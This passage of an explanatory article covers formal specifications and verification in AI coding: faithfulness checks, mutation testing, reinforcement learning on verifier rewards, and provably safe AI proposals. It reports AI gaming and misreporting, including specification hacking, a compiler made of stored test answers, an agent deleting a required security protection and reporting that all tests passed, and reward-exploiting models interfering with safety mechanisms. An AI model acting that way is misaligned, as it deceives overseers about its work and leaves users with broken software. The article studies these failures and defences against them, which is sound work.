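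One of these bugs was in a function that wraps text. The function's comment gives a maximum number of characters per line. Without seeing the code, GPT-4 turned this into the condition that no line of the result exceeds this limit. The faulty code indented later lines without leaving room for the indent, so some were too long.

The experiment's tests included inputs already known to trigger each bug. A developer looking for unknown bugs would not know those inputs. They would also face many false alarms, because even in the better of two set-ups, a single postcondition from GPT-4 held for the corrected code only 39 per cent of the time.

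Endres and colleagues deliberately asked models for postconditions covering only one aspect of a function. When asked for complete postconditions, the models tended to reimplement the whole function inside them and make mistakes. For a task that replaces single spaces with underscores and long runs of spaces with a dash, GPT-4's complete postcondition was wrong. Its simpler postcondition, that the result contains no spaces, was correct, but a function that deletes all the text also satisfies it.

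### claimcheck: translation without seeing the request

Someone with a finished specification needs to know what it guarantees. Nada Amin built a tool for this purpose, claimcheck, during a hackathon in early 2026, as fernanda explains in *New open tool*, a newsletter from the company Midspiral. That October, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) published a large test of the tool in *claimcheck*.

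The tool uses two models. A translator that hasn't seen the request describes in plain English what the specification guarantees. A judge then compares this description with the request and either confirms that they match or names the difference. Clover included a similar comparison among its six checks.

In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array a and return the result c. The postcondition is

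a[0..a.Length − 1] == c[..]

In Dafny, a slice leaves out the element at the position given after the two dots, so this one contains everything except the last element. The translator wrote that c contains "all elements except the last one", and the judge reported that the request was to remove the first. A user could also spot the mistake from the translator's sentence, without knowing how Dafny numbers positions.

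The translator must not see the request, because the request could bias its description. For example, a model that has just read "remove the front element" could report that the front element is gone when the formal text only contains a slice of roughly the right shape. When Amster and colleagues showed the translator the request, the share of mismatches the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. The judge also did better without the formal text, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms.

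*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) presents Monty, a similar system for Java. One model describes a generated condition, and another compares the description with the original clause by clause.

### What claimcheck catches and misses

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs, each made up of a request and a formal text. The 362 Dafny pairs come from Clover's textbook programs. The Lean, Isabelle and Rocq pairs state problems from a mathematics competition, so most of the benchmark isn't about programs.

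In 1,380 pairs, one text has been changed and no longer matches the other. One altered specification for a program that swaps two integers, for example, covers only the case where the first integer is 0. Another 1,029 pairs contain a harmless rewrite, such as two postconditions joined by "and". Without these harmless rewrites, a judge could score well just by noticing which specifications looked edited.

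The table shows the average of two percentages: the share of mismatched pairs that a method disputes and the share of matching pairs that it confirms. Random guessing would score 50.

| | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| One model sees both texts and a list of what to look for | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

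The middle row is the fairer comparison, because claimcheck's judge receives the same list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches. The two-step method gains 4 to 6 points over that row.

On Dafny, claimcheck caught 94.5 per cent of the mismatches and wrongly disputed about 8 per cent of the matching pairs. This false-alarm rate was 22 per cent on Rocq and about 13 per cent on Lean, where claimcheck caught 88.4 per cent of the mismatches. The single model with the list caught 95.9 per cent of the mismatches on Lean, but its false-alarm rate was about 30 per cent. Someone who cares most about catching errors might therefore prefer the single model for Lean.

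An alarm's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 Dafny specifications were unfaithful, then at the benchmark's rates claimcheck would flag about 95 of them and miss about five. It would also flag about 75 of the 900 faithful ones, so more than four in ten alarms would be false.

These rates may not carry over to the mistakes that models make on their own. Most of the mismatched statements in Isabelle and Rocq are the opposite of the original, which is easy to notice. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on Lean statements written by a model and labelled by people. The translation method scored 0.65 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, and showing one model both texts scored 0.85.

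The advantage of translating also shrinks as judges improve. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a single call given both texts and the list did about as well as a version of claimcheck whose judge is also given the formal text. All the benchmark's specifications are short, so the tests do not show whether translation would help more with long ones.

Even a perfect judge can only compare a specification with the words of the request, so it could confirm either reading of "remove duplicates". The benchmark leaves out Clover's 60 cases where the description and the specification are both weakened, because the two often still agree. A person reading the translation might notice what is missing, but Amster and colleagues tested only models as judges.

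A different prompt can make omissions easier to see. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) has a model think of the smallest program that would satisfy a specification, then describe the problem that program solves. For the specification "ys is in order", the smallest program returns an empty list, so the description would look nothing like a request to sort.

### Breaking the program on purpose

Mutation checks look for the same weakness without a translation, by testing whether a specification accepts deliberately broken versions of a program, called mutants.

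Dafny's documentation includes a binary search that returns the position of a number in an array, or −1 if it finds nothing. The program has no postcondition, so Dafny checks little beyond whether the search stays inside the array. If someone changes "return mid" to "return −1", the function reports every number as missing, and Dafny still accepts it.

Endres and colleagues turned the idea into a score:

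score = mutants that the postcondition rejects / all mutants

One mutant of a sorting function might return the input unchanged, another might return an empty list, and a third might drop repeated numbers. The postcondition "ys is in order" rejects only the first, so it scores 1/3. Also requiring ys to be a rearrangement of xs raises the score to 1.

Mutation tools traditionally make one small change, such as turning "<" into "≤", but real mistakes often affect more of the program. Endres and colleagues therefore had language models write many solutions to each task and kept the wrong ones. Conditions that checked only the type of a result, such as whether it was a whole number, rejected 14 per cent of these wrong solutions on average. Conditions that required part of the result to equal a particular expression rejected 82 per cent, but the models wrote them far less often than type checks.

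Lahiri describes a version that needs no program, only examples of inputs and correct outputs. A tool changes each output and checks whether the specification rejects it. In one case, GPT-4 had written a postcondition for a function that returns the elements two arrays share. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But for the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the postcondition still holds when the tool changes the output from [2, 3] to an empty list. To reject the empty list, it needed "if and only if" where GPT-4 had written "if".

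Mutation can also raise false alarms, because a changed program may still be right. A mutant of "remove duplicates" that keeps the last copy of each number instead of the first turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] rather than [3, 1]. The specification should reject this mutant only if the user cares about order. A surviving mutant can therefore show what to ask the user next.

A verifier can also reject a mutant because the change breaks a loop invariant that the proof needs, even though the specification allows the new output. Running the mutants on test inputs and checking the outputs against the specification avoids this problem, but it covers only those inputs.

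### When the specification is as long as the program

All these checks get harder as the specification grows. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a document precise enough to generate a working program must resemble code. Her example is OpenAI's prose specification for Symphony, a program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published the specification and invited people to have an AI build the program from it. The document is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code and contains lists of database fields and passages of pseudocode. When Gonzalez gave it to Claude Code, the program it produced had several bugs and, after she had them fixed, still made no progress on a simple task.

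Her test involved no formal specification and no verifier, which might have caught some of the bugs. A formal version would not necessarily be easier to read, however. Symphony's rule for retrying after a failure is

delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum)

in milliseconds. The program waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a default limit of five minutes. A complete specification has to contain this formula or something equivalent, and so does the code. Much business software consists of such rules, and a proof that the code follows them gives little protection against a wrong rule. *The Specification Spectrum* goes further and argues that for a messy real-world application, the formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the program.

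Other programs have a short specification because the desired result is much simpler than the method. For example, the one-line specification of sorting applies to every sorting algorithm, however intricate. The length of a proof does not indicate the length of the specification, so readers cannot tell how long SafeJIT's specification is from the roughly 485,000 lines of Lean that *SafeJIT* (2026) reports for 6,500 lines of C.

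An online bank has short rules too, though they cover only part of what it must do. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had an AI write a program that transfers money between accounts. The main rule is that the total of all balances never changes, because a transfer subtracts an amount from one account and adds it to another. When Farchi added scheduled and recurring transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but the rule and its proof stayed the same. Farchi relied on checks that compare the totals while the program runs, and did not prove that the code follows the specification.

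The rule stayed short because it leaves much out. A program that never moves money satisfies it, and so does one that pays a bill from a stranger's account. The rest of the specification grew because it had to describe a clock and a list of planned transfers. When an AI wrote the full conditions for a transfer, it omitted the requirement that the paying account belong to the person making the payment. The proof could not expose this omission, because the total stays the same whoever pays. Farchi found it by reading the conditions.

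The proof also assumes that the two accounts are different. If someone transfers 10 from an account to itself, Farchi's definition gives that account two new balances, one 10 lower and one 10 higher. Asking what that transfer should do would have exposed the gap, and any customer of the bank could have answered.

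## Training a model on a verifier's verdict

In most of the projects so far, a verifier checked a model's work but did not change the model. Developers can also use the verdicts to train the model, through reinforcement learning. Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes several programs for the same specification.
2. The verifier checks each program, and a reward function turns the verdict into a number, the reward.
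3. A training algorithm makes programs like the better ones more likely and programs like the worse ones less likely.

GRPO, a common algorithm for the third step, gives each program an "advantage" relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of eight programs verifies and the other seven receive no reward, the advantage is about +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When each of K programs succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the group includes both successes and failures is 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. With eight programs, that is 94 per cent if p is 0.3 but only 15 per cent if p is 0.02. Training therefore depends on tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

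Using a verifier's verdict as the reward avoids two problems with human ratings and tests. People may give high ratings to code that merely looks right, and tests cover only some inputs. The verifier also needs nobody to label the answers. But training then rewards anything that the specification allows, including behavior that nobody wanted.

### A small model learns to satisfy Dafny

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis by Max Tan at MIT, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that is small by current standards. Tan trained it on 618 Dafny tasks, which the vericoding benchmark had derived from the Python exercises in APPS. Each task has a description, a specification and an empty function body. The model wrote eight programs per task, and each program earned

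- 1.0 if it compiled and Dafny verified it,
- 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify,
- 0 otherwise.

A program also earned nothing if it changed the precondition or postcondition, or used a command that switches verification off. The partial reward of 0.1 was meant to get training started. The untrained model almost never produced a verified program, so without partial credit, all eight programs in most groups would have earned zero.

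On 265 tasks held out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The thesis also gives these figures as percentages, but they are not pass rates, because a program that verifies earns 1 and one that only compiles earns 0.1. An average of 0.581 therefore means that between 53 and 58 per cent of the programs verified, which is still a large gain. For comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved 37 per cent of the benchmark's APPS tasks with five attempts at each. With further training, the average on the training tasks kept rising, to 0.752, while the average on the held-out tasks fell to 0.539.

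### Programs that return zero

Tan then read the model's programs for five of the held-out tasks at successive stages of training. The programs had become short and repetitive, and many earned their reward through specification hacking.

One task was about packing cowbells, but its postcondition required only that the result be at least 0. The model's entire program was "result := 0", and Dafny correctly accepted it. In another task, the result had to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), which the file already defined as a × b − a − b + 1. The model's program only called that function.

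The cowbell program is useless to a user. The farm program would satisfy a user because it returns the right area, but the model earned the full reward without practising anything it would need on a task that does not include the answer.

The model also drifted towards programs that compiled but did not verify, because these earned 0.1. GRPO makes this incentive stronger than the 0.1 reward suggests, because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. If one program compiles and the other seven do not, its advantage is +2.65, the same as for a verified program when the other seven only compile. Training therefore favours compiling in groups where nothing verifies as strongly as it favours proofs in other groups.

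Tan concludes that the reward did not malfunction, because it was given for exactly what the contracts required. The model had not used any of the tricks that fool a checker outright, so the check for cheating had nothing to detect. The cowbell program would also meet the thesis's stricter definition of success, which requires an unchanged specification and no forbidden commands. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the overall gain came from hacking.

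### What changed after filtering

Tan responded by removing bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the benchmark's Dafny tasks from 0 to 3 on how well the specification matched the description, how much of the answer it gave away, and how hard the task was. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, just under half, but only 29 per cent of the APPS tasks, which the first experiment had drawn on. Some flawed tasks probably remain, because Tan deliberately allowed specifications to give away a little of the answer and AI judges often overlook mismatches.

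On the filtered tasks, the same kind of training raised the average held-out reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but it fell to 0.097 by the end. Tan regards the new signal as more trustworthy but sparser, because fewer groups contain both successes and failures. The final average may not reflect any verified programs. A model would earn that average if 97 per cent of its programs compiled and none verified, and the published averages do not rule this out.

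Tan next trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and gave it up to four attempts at each task, with Dafny's error messages shown between attempts. A success on the first attempt received a reward of 1, each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter, and changing the specification carried a penalty of 0.5. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent. The thesis's summary reports a rise from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent, but the 9.7 figure is the smaller model's average reward for a single attempt. Much of the improvement was in writing valid Dafny. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5 to 67 per cent, while the share that verified rose from 1 or 2 per cent to about 10.

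### Rewarding specifications that exclude wrong answers

A model that writes specifications can satisfy a verifier even more easily, by writing a specification that every program meets. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also rewards a specification for rejecting wrong outputs. Its models receive a finished Dafny program without annotations and add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants.

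A language model proposes test inputs for the program, and the researchers' system runs the program on them to get the real outputs. The language model then suggests plausible wrong outputs, and the system counts how many the specification rejects. One example program returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3, and for the empty array the wrong output is 99.

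A specification receives 0.05 if the system can extract Dafny code from the model's answer, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if the code verifies, and up to 0.50 more depending on the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. The table applies this scoring to the example.

| Specification | Wrong outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "ensures true", without a penalty | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
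| For non-empty arrays, no element is larger than the result | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| The same, and the result occurs in the array | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| The same, and the result is −1 for an empty array | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Any specification that Dafny fails to verify | not counted | 0.20 |

The postcondition "ensures true" is vacuous, yet it would receive more than twice the reward of a serious attempt with an incomplete proof. A model could easily learn to use it early in training, when most of its serious attempts fail.

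Huang and colleagues added two safeguards. A specification earns nothing if the model changes the program or uses "assume" statements, which Dafny accepts without proof. It also earns nothing if it contains a trivial condition such as "ensures true" or "requires false". The second safeguard does not remove the incentive entirely. The condition "the result is at least −1" is true of the example program and is not trivial in this sense, so it would still earn 0.50 even though it rejects none of the four wrong outputs.

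The team trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on 4,389 programs and tested them mainly on 232 longer programs from another source. With eight attempts per program, the 7-billion-parameter model increased its share of programs with a verified specification from 11.2 to 16.8 per cent, and the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.4 to 27.0 per cent. The paper's figures of 50 and 26 per cent are correct as relative gains, but the model still failed on most programs. GPT-5.1 produced verified specifications for 22.8 per cent of programs but rejected slightly fewer wrong outputs.

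Removing parts of the reward shows that both verification and tests are needed. With one attempt per program, a smaller model trained on the full reward wrote specifications that rejected 22.2 per cent of the wrong outputs. Without the tests, the share fell to 19.1 per cent. Without the reward for verification, it rose to 29.4 per cent, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning began. Only verification penalises a postcondition that rejects wrong outputs by rejecting every output, including the right ones.

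The team also compared its method with a reward for writing a specification at least as strong as an existing reference. In one example, a program searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference specification requires only that if the result is true, the name is in the list, so a program that always returns false would satisfy it. The model trained with the reference-based reward added one condition, covering a match in the first position. This earned the full reward, but the specification rejected only five of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with SpecRL wrote that the result is true if and only if the name is in the list, which rejects all eight.

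SpecRL takes the program's outputs as correct, so it does not measure whether a specification matches a request. If the example program returned the smallest number by mistake, a specification requiring the largest number would fail to verify, and one requiring the smallest could earn the full reward.

### A compiler made of stored answers

Developers more often train coding models on tests, which are easier to produce than specifications. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a test score decides which program is kept. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests check one feature at a time, and hidden tests check the same features in combination. Coding agents wrote many versions of each program, and a search procedure used the visible test scores to decide which to develop further. The experiments involved no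 training, but they created a similar pressure to score well on the visible tests.

In one run, the agent had to build a C compiler. It compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, ran them, and stored the expected outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up each program in this table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

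A formal specification could have excluded the table:

∀ p, x: valid(p) → run(compile(p), x) = meaning(p, x)

For every valid C program p and every input x, the compiled program must match p's behavior under the definition of C. A compiler that only looks up programs in a finite table cannot satisfy this, because there are infinitely many valid programs. But the main theorem about CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, covers only programs that CompCert compiles without reporting an error. A compiler that used the table and reported an error for every other program could satisfy a theorem of that form, so the specification must also require the compiler to accept valid programs.

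Changing the tests is an easier defence than writing a formal definition of C. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) grades agents on modified versions of public tests so that memorised answers no longer match, but the modified tests still cover only some inputs.

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked alone but not together, such as database commands that each passed their own tests but failed in a combined query. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set narrowed the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 percentage points for the database, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler.

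Databases have produced other failures of this kind. The agent in Lorica's account made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. Its code would have failed a specification that every saved record must be readable later. *GenDB-V* (2026) reports less obvious errors, where AI-written query code passed its tests but silently returned wrong answers on other valid data. The paper's proved code accepted every valid database but lost much of its speed advantage when the data changed.

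### Proving that a task contradicts itself

A test can also require the wrong result, so that only a wrong program can pass. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) look for such tasks before an agent starts work. They took 349 real programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81 per cent of the altered tasks. One agent deleted a security protection it had been told to keep, and reported that all tests passed.

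Suppose a description asks for a function that removes duplicates and keeps the first copy of each number, but a test expects [3, 1, 3] to become [1, 3]. SpecGuard would handle this in three steps:

1. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests. It writes the intended behaviour as a Lean function, which returns [3, 1].
2. A second agent translates the test into Lean as it stands, with the expected output [1, 3].
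3. A third agent connects the two, and Lean checks whether they disagree.

If they do, Lean's kernel confirms a proof that

¬∃ f: Spec(f) ∧ Tests(f)

No program f can satisfy both the specification and the tests. The proof is easy because Lean only has to run the function and compare the results. It is hard to make sure that both translations are faithful and describe the same situation. The first agent should not see the tests, because it might copy the faulty requirement into the specification.

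With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51 per cent of the altered tasks and wrongly cleared 8 per cent. When the same model judged the tasks directly, it wrongly cleared 40 per cent. SpecGuard raised false alarms on 6 per cent of the unaltered tasks, compared with 2 per cent for direct judgement, and it often reached no conclusion. In a manual check of 60 proofs from four models, 52 used faithful specifications. Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts from GitHub. SpecGuard found nine, eight of them with a proof.

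Developers could screen training tasks in the same way. If they also removed tasks on which SpecGuard reached no conclusion, they would catch about 92 per cent of the altered tasks but lose 24 per cent of the sound ones. That loss may be acceptable when tasks are plentiful, but Dafny tasks are scarce. The method would also miss the cowbell problem. A specification that requires only a result of at least 0 contradicts nothing, because the intended program satisfies it too.

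### Is one verifier enough?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that no fixed reward can keep working as models improve. A good reward must be practical to use at scale, reflect what people want, and be hard for a model to exploit. The team thinks existing methods usually meet only two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they capture little of what people want. AI judges capture more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too expensive to use at scale. Developers therefore have to combine several checks and keep revising them.

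The team's experiments support combining checks. During training with tests, agents that retrieved an existing solution passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent overall, so the reward favoured this shortcut. Agents that tampered with the tests passed less often than average. After the team added an AI judge to remove bad tasks and a monitor to watch how agents reached their answers, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent.

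The broader claim is less convincing for formal specifications. The team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves as required. But a proof checker does not have to decide this, because the model supplies a proof and the checker rejects any program without a valid one. A good specification, such as "the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input", also excludes the same wrong programs however capable the model becomes. The argument does apply fully to specifications that leave something out, as most do, because a stronger model is more likely to find the omission.

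Verifiers can have bugs that training exploits. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes fuzzing verifiers before training. In one experiment, a deliberately faulty checker for arithmetic answers accepted the first number anywhere in a response. A simple search guided by its verdicts reached an average reward of 0.97, but a stricter checker accepted only 15 per cent of those answers. The experiments were small and artificial, but Lean's two kernel bugs of July 2026 show that mature proof checkers can have faults too.

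Additional checks written by an AI help only if they are reliable. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), coding agents wrote checkers from plain-language specifications. The checkers missed a violation on 18 to 35 per cent of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27 per cent.

### Skills and habits outside the verifier

The value of this training depends partly on whether it also improves work that no verifier checks. The evidence that it does is thin. SpecRL's gains carried over to programs from other sources, but these were still Dafny programs judged by the same verifier. The Qwen Team's models improved on other sets of programming tasks, but those had tests. Tan leaves open whether practice with one verifier helps with another, such as Lean or Verus. A model may mostly learn Dafny's syntax, or which shortcuts a particular reward allows.

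Biyani and Dvijotham cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit rewards during training went on to misbehave in other ways, including by interfering with safety mechanisms. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. Neither result is about formal proofs, but a closer case is Goedel, the translation model that often turned false mathematical claims into provable ones, probably because of how it was rewarded in training.

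## The proposal to deploy proved programs in place of neural networks

A verifier can check a program that a model writes, but it cannot check how the model itself will behave in other situations. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-author of the vericoding benchmark, wants to avoid this problem by never deploying the most powerful networks. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes three steps instead:

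1. Developers train a powerful neural network, which learns new algorithms and knowledge.
2. People write formal specifications, and the AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification.
3. A small proof checker confirms the proofs, and people deploy the programs without the network.

Tegmark compares this to how people would treat a human inventor. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer. Tegmark thinks controllable tools made this way could do much of what people want from advanced AI, including curing cancer.

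People would not have to read the programs or the proofs, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark says a checker takes 300 lines of Python. Most of the projects described so far rely on larger tools, such as Lean, whose kernel had two serious bugs in July 2026. Tegmark's evidence that AI can do the second step is the vericoding benchmark, where models received a finished specification, usually for a single small function.

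### How much of a network's knowledge can become code?

The proposal depends on how much of a network's knowledge the network can write out as code. Tegmark calls this share the "extractable fraction" and conjectures that it rises as networks become more intelligent. His analogy is that cats can't write code at all, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. If the trend continues, a superintelligent network could write out most of its knowledge.

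Two species are weak evidence for a trend, and people differ from cats in having language and schools as well as greater intelligence. Tegmark gives no measurements of how the fraction changes between weaker and stronger networks.

It is also easy to mistake other progress for support. The conjecture is about a ratio:

extractable fraction = knowledge the network can write as proved code / all its knowledge

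Results on coding benchmarks could improve even if the conjecture is false. Suppose knowledge could be measured in units, and a network has 100 units and can write out 20 of them as proved code. If its successor has 1,000 units and can write out 100, it produces five times as much proved code, but the fraction of its knowledge that it can write out falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

"Extractable" needs a definition too. In one sense, every network is fully extractable, because its weights and the arithmetic that combines them are a program. A developer could copy that program into another language and prove that the copy always gives the same output, but the copy would reproduce all of the network's mistakes. The conversion makes AI safer only if the new program has a specification that people can judge without relying on the network.

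A faster sorting algorithm would pass this test, because the specification of sorting existed before the algorithm. A network that finds tumours in medical scans is a harder case. The obvious postcondition is that the program returns "true" if and only if the patient has a tumour. But the program receives only the pixels of a scan, and nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels indicate a tumour. Developers train networks for such tasks because they don't know how to write the rule.

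Agarwal and colleagues found with contest problems that a model may be able to write an algorithm but not to specify correctly what the algorithm should achieve. In Tegmark's plan, a person writes the specification, which may be difficult if the network has discovered something that no person understands yet.

Researchers could test the conjecture directly by having several generations of models write proved programs for tasks that networks already do well, then comparing each program's accuracy with the network's. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing library Hypothesis, expects a gap to remain, and predicts in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. If so, people would have to give up those abilities or deploy some networks anyway.

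### What the Signal proofs cover

Tegmark also mentions a project to verify Signal, which he predicts will be the first formally verified messaging app. The project, Signal Shot, is a joint effort of Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the foundation and the Lean FRO announced it in April 2026 as a challenge to the wider research community.

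The slides for *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describe the plan. One group proves that Signal's protocols are secure as abstract designs, while another translates Signal's Rust functions into Lean and proves that they compute the right results. The project must then connect the two sets of proofs, and after that address how the app manages sessions and combines its protocols.

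One function in the slides does arithmetic on numbers so large that the program stores each in five 64-bit parts. Its authors optimised it for speed, which makes it hard to see whether it is right. The main postcondition is

value(output) ≡ value(input) (mod p)

This means the two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed prime p. The specification also limits the size of the output and each of its parts. It has no precondition. In April, people wrote these specifications, and coding agents could write the proofs.

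Google DeepMind published the largest result so far on 10 November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. One co-author, Sam Schlesinger of Google, is also listed as a Signal Shot collaborator. Like Anthropic's no-crash theorems, the proofs are about compiled machine code, here for 64-bit ARM processors. DeepMind's method relies on a formal model of the processor, whereas Signal Shot's relies on the translation from Rust to Lean and on the compiler.

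The proofs cover the handshake in which two people's devices agree on a secret, and the "ratchet" that gives every message a new key. In its simplest form, a ratchet computes each key from the one before:

k₂ = h(k₁), k₃ = h(k₂), and so on

The function h is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the phone deletes each key after use. A thief who steals k₃ can compute k₄ but not k₂, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. To protect later messages as well, the phones regularly mix in new secrets that the thief does not have. This works as long as the thief does not interfere while the phones are mixing them in.

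To state such a property formally, the specification has to define what an attacker can do. In DeepMind's version, the attacker controls the network and the servers, and may steal long-term keys or everything one of the two parties has stored. One set of theorems assumes that encryption is perfect, meaning nobody can read a message without its key. Another covers attackers that are programs with limited computing power, but only on conventional computers, not quantum ones.

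Researchers drafted the specifications with the help of AI models, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, and the team wrote none of the proof by hand. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that five people did the proof work in four weeks. That is 20 person-weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, although the two projects proved different kinds of properties.

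The result depends on about 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions, and another 8,000 that describe the processor. This is a small fraction of the proof but a lot of text to get right, since CLEVER's much shorter human-written specifications contained many errors. To test its specifications, the DeepMind team put two old vulnerabilities back into a copy of libsignal. The agents proved that both versions were insecure, so the specifications rule out at least these two bugs. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's explanation that agents also audited the finished work and picked out about one per cent of it for people to recheck.

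The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified, perhaps because experts had already studied the protocol closely. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company and Signal had earlier analysed formal models of the handshake. DeepMind's proofs add a link between the protocol and the running code.

The proofs cover only a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one chats, not a full messaging app, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains. They leave out group chats, the code that generates keys, and attacks that infer keys from timing or power use. They assume that the basic cryptographic functions work as described, that each person uses a single device, and that both already hold the other's identity key. Signal recently added a ratchet designed to recover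 from key theft even against quantum computers, but the anoni.net community notes that the proof shows only that the combined system is no weaker than the older one.

The project is relevant to Tegmark's proposal because it is good evidence that AI can make proofs about important software practical. It does not test his conjecture, since people designed Signal's protocol and wrote its code.

### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

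The Signal proof needs a description of the attacker, and a proof about Tegmark's rocket would need a description of the rocket, its engines and the station's orbit. Tegmark, Bengio and 15 other researchers developed this idea into a general framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that has a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components:

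- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides evidence, such as a proof or a limit on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The definition adds three conditions. The specification must express the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee must be quantitative. The world model must include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, be conservative.

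A simple guarantee of this kind has the form

for every w in W: P_w(A violates S) ≤ ε

Here A is the AI system, S is the safety specification, W is a set of world models that might be right, and ε is the largest acceptable risk. P_w is the probability according to model w. Researchers who are unsure how the world works can put more models into W. The guarantee then holds under more circumstances but is harder to prove.

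Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because tests can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests must also be very long to show that failures are rare. A self-driving car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. The test results may also no longer apply if other drivers later behave differently around such cars.

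They also cite the safety record of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. The example supports using engineering models more than formal proofs, since bridge engineers mostly rely on calculations with generous safety margins.

The framework is broader than Tegmark's proposal because the guarantee can apply to an AI system's output instead of the system itself. For example, a neural network could still propose a plan, as long as a verifier checks the plan. Dalrymple was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder whose Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop tools for this approach.

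### From a sorted list to an unharmed patient

The complete specification of a sorting function was

{true} C {ys is in order, and ys is a rearrangement of xs}

Both lists are in the computer's memory, and whether ys is in order does not depend on anything outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Sorting belongs at the highest level, which has no world model because the specification holds in every possible world.

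Now suppose that a program controls an insulin pump, and the requirement is

{true} C {the patient is not harmed}

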